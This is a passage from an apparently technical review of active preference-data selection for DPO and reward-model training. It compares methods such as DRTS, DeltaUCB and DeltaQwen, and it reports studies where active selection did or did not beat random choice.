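| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible difference in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
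| DeltaQwen | A large model's response and a small model's | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The two new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, also needed far fewer labels. A language model trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules did better than one trained on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on a full dataset chosen without active selection. Another language model provided all the labels. About half of DRTS's average gain came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, which also uses a language model as its judge.

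For the language model, picking the most uncertain comparison did worse than picking at random, which seems to contradict the earlier discussion of informative questions. This is probably because a pair in DPO is both a question about what people prefer and a training example that shows the model a good response and a bad one. A pair with an obvious winner can be an excellent training example even though it reveals little about people's preferences.

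DeltaQwen makes no queries and uses no labels. It assumes that a response from a model with 32 billion parameters is better than one from a model with 0.6 billion. It had the highest average score for language models, but its reward model was by far the worst in the table. It also did much worse when the researchers replaced DPO with two other training algorithms.

Two responses that are almost equally good can still make a good query for learning a reward function if they differ in substance, as the fast and cautious drives did in the earlier example.

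### When random choice does as well

Oh and colleagues tested whether active selection is worth the computation in online DPO, where the model keeps generating new responses as it trains. Their active method picks the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable, then the pairs of responses with the largest difference in implicit reward, which is how much more likely a response has become since training began. They used four models with up to 7 billion parameters and several judges, including versions of GPT-5. Active selection didn't consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

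This is hard to reconcile with the success of DRTS, which also selects pairs with large differences. The different response pools may explain the conflict. Melikidze and colleagues' 30 models differ greatly in ability, so some pairs have a very large quality gap. Oh and colleagues sampled all their candidates from the model in training, so the responses were probably much more alike. Their score also can't distinguish between responses at first, because the implicit reward of every response is zero until training has changed the model.

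Active selection did help when Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, a fragile case in which random selection sometimes caused the model's general abilities to collapse. With two of the judges, random selection lowered its benchmark accuracy by about 10 and 12 points on average, with large differences between runs, while active selection kept the average change below half a point. The stronger models showed much smaller differences. The study tested only one active method, so a better selection score or a more varied pool might still have beaten random choice.

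In most of these studies, a program answers the questions. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* includes a test with crowd-sourced human answers about simulated robots. In that test, none of the methods did better with active selection than with random selection, and none learned to predict the answers well. The answers came from many people, but the methods assume one person with one reward function. This could make a question look informative when the uncertainty comes from people disagreeing.

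### Writing new text queries

Few methods write a new text query instead of selecting from samples. Nadagouda and colleagues synthesise ideal pairs by formula, but when they tested their approach on text summaries, they had to choose from existing ones. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) creates new pairs among a language model's internal vectors, as ReQueST did with latent states, but uses them as extra training data without asking anyone about them. The picture system of Schacht and colleagues comes closest because it writes new prompts, but people compare the resulting pictures, not the text.

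Melikidze and colleagues' current method generates 30 responses to every prompt and uses only two. They suggest choosing the models before generating any responses. If a system could predict which two models would give the most useful pair, it would need to generate only those two responses.
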